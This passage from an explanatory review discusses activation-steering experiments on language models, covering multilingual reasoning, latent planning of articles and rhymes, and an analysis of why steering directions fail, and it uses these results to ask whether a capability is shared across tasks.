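Steering can also test whether reasoning is separate from another ability. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model's reasoning is largely independent of the language of the question, and that activity specific to that language interferes with it. They averaged a model's activity on questions in each of 11 languages, from English to Swahili, and found the directions along which these averages differ. In the middle layers, they subtracted the part of the activity along those directions, then restored it in higher layers.

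The experiments tested ten models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics (MGSM), common sense (XWinograd) and knowledge (a multilingual MMLU). The average score rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by between 0.5 and 5.9 points. One model's mathematics score in Swahili doubled, but only from 3.2% to 6.4%.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the strength of the intervention in three models. Mathematics scores rose as they removed more of the language-specific activity and fell when they amplified it. The test requires this kind of graded, two-way change, but they report it only for mathematics, so their results don't show whether scores on several tasks change in proportion.

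Removing more language information also made the models answer in English more often, whatever the language of the question, especially when the removal reached the upper layers. A model might score higher just because it switched to its best language. But switching can't explain the gains in the main experiment, where the upper layers kept their language information and the models answered in the language of the question about as often as before.

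Other results fit the proposal less well. Zhao and colleagues report that the removal left activity on English questions in Qwen2.5-7B largely unchanged, but the model's English common-sense score rose from 73% to 78%. English scores on that benchmark rose in nine of the ten models. If the removal worked by taking away interference from other languages, English should have gained little. Removing the same number of random directions would help show how much of the gain is related to language. The relative gains on different tasks also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores rose by 0.9 points on mathematics and 5.9 on common sense, while in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions they rose by 3.5 and 1.6 points. This variation isn't strong evidence against a shared capability, because the loadings may differ between models.

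### Planning a word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning that models might do without writing anything about it. They say a model plans if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a suitable lead-up to it (backward planning). For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant".

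One study used a relative of the sparse autoencoder on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to find features that represent the word a model plans to write after "a" or "an". When a model chose the right article, the researchers set these features to zero, which made that article less likely. When it chose the wrong one, they multiplied the features by five, which made the right article more likely. Both effects appeared almost only when the right article was "an". The more common "a" hardly depended on the features, probably because the models write it by default. Amplifying random features did not help.

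Rhyming needs planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first line of a couplet, weakened the features for its rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The 14B model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhymes without steering. But the models did not adapt the words before the rhyme to lead up to it. When steered towards the new rhyme, they reached it about as often from the line they had written without steering as from the one they had written with it. In another test, Hanna and Ameisen steered models towards a chosen word as the models continued simple stories. Larger models often wrote the word, but few outputs were coherent and included both the word and a suitable lead-up.

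Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models learn to plan for particular tasks, starting with common ones, and have no single mechanism for planning. Anyone who treats planning as a capability shared across tasks would have to explain why a model plans for "an" but not for a rhyme. The result may not hold for larger models, since earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found backward planning in couplets.

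### Why a direction can fail

When steering has no effect on a task, the model may lack the capability, or the steering direction may be poor. In a clear example of a poor direction, Cai and colleagues tried to steer three models into ending every answer with "Hope this helps!" No steering method ever succeeded, but the models could do it when prompted to.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, analysed why directions fail. They measured how much a small push along v raises the probability that the next token expresses a given concept, and showed that the rise is approximately

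σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

Here p is the model's probability for each possible next token, and r is a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. J describes how each token's score responds to changes in h, so Jv is the change in the scores for a push of strength 1. σ_p and Corr_p are the standard deviation and correlation across tokens, weighted by p.

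The first term, capacity, is large if the push has much effect on the output at all. The second, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens. If P is 0.5, responsiveness is 0.5, but if P is 0.0001, it is only 0.01, so the same push does far less. The last term, alignment, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens or others.

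Shafran and Geva tested steering on four models and 50 concepts, comparing contexts where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all in their top quarters with contexts where one of them was in its bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept made the model less likely to express it.

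The best direction also depends on the context. Shafran and Geva found that the best direction for a concept in one context had at most 40% of the alignment of the best direction in another. A probe that detects a concept well may also be poor at producing it. When they restricted probes to directions with high capacity, steering improved by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Their formula applies to small pushes and to concepts that particular words express. Solving a mathematics problem isn't such a concept, so these percentages don't apply to it, but directions for reasoning could well fail for the same reasons.

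Older work on multiple-choice questions found similar unreliability. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that, for many of the behaviours it tested, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. An average gain can hide this, so researchers should check results question by question. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions in the same experiments generalised best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering, as we would expect from low responsiveness.

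A model may also store information in a form that no single direction captures. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) describes earlier experiments that used methods that find only linear patterns to remove grammatical information from the early layers of BERT, an older language model. The information often reappeared in later layers, probably because BERT had also stored it in a nonlinear form.

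These failures weaken the proportional-change test. The test assumes that an intervention changes η by the same amount for every task, but a fixed push might raise η on logic puzzles, do nothing on code and lower it on mathematics, just because v fits those contexts differently. A reversal is strong evidence against a shared capability after fine-tuning, but weaker evidence after steering.

Researchers can reduce this problem by finding a separate direction for each indicator task and checking that it improves answers to new questions of the same kind more than a random direction does. They should test it on the other tasks only after it passes this check, both adding and subtracting it at several strengths. If the directions for logic and geometry each improve their own task but neither affects the other, a poor direction is a less convincing explanation for the lack of transfer.
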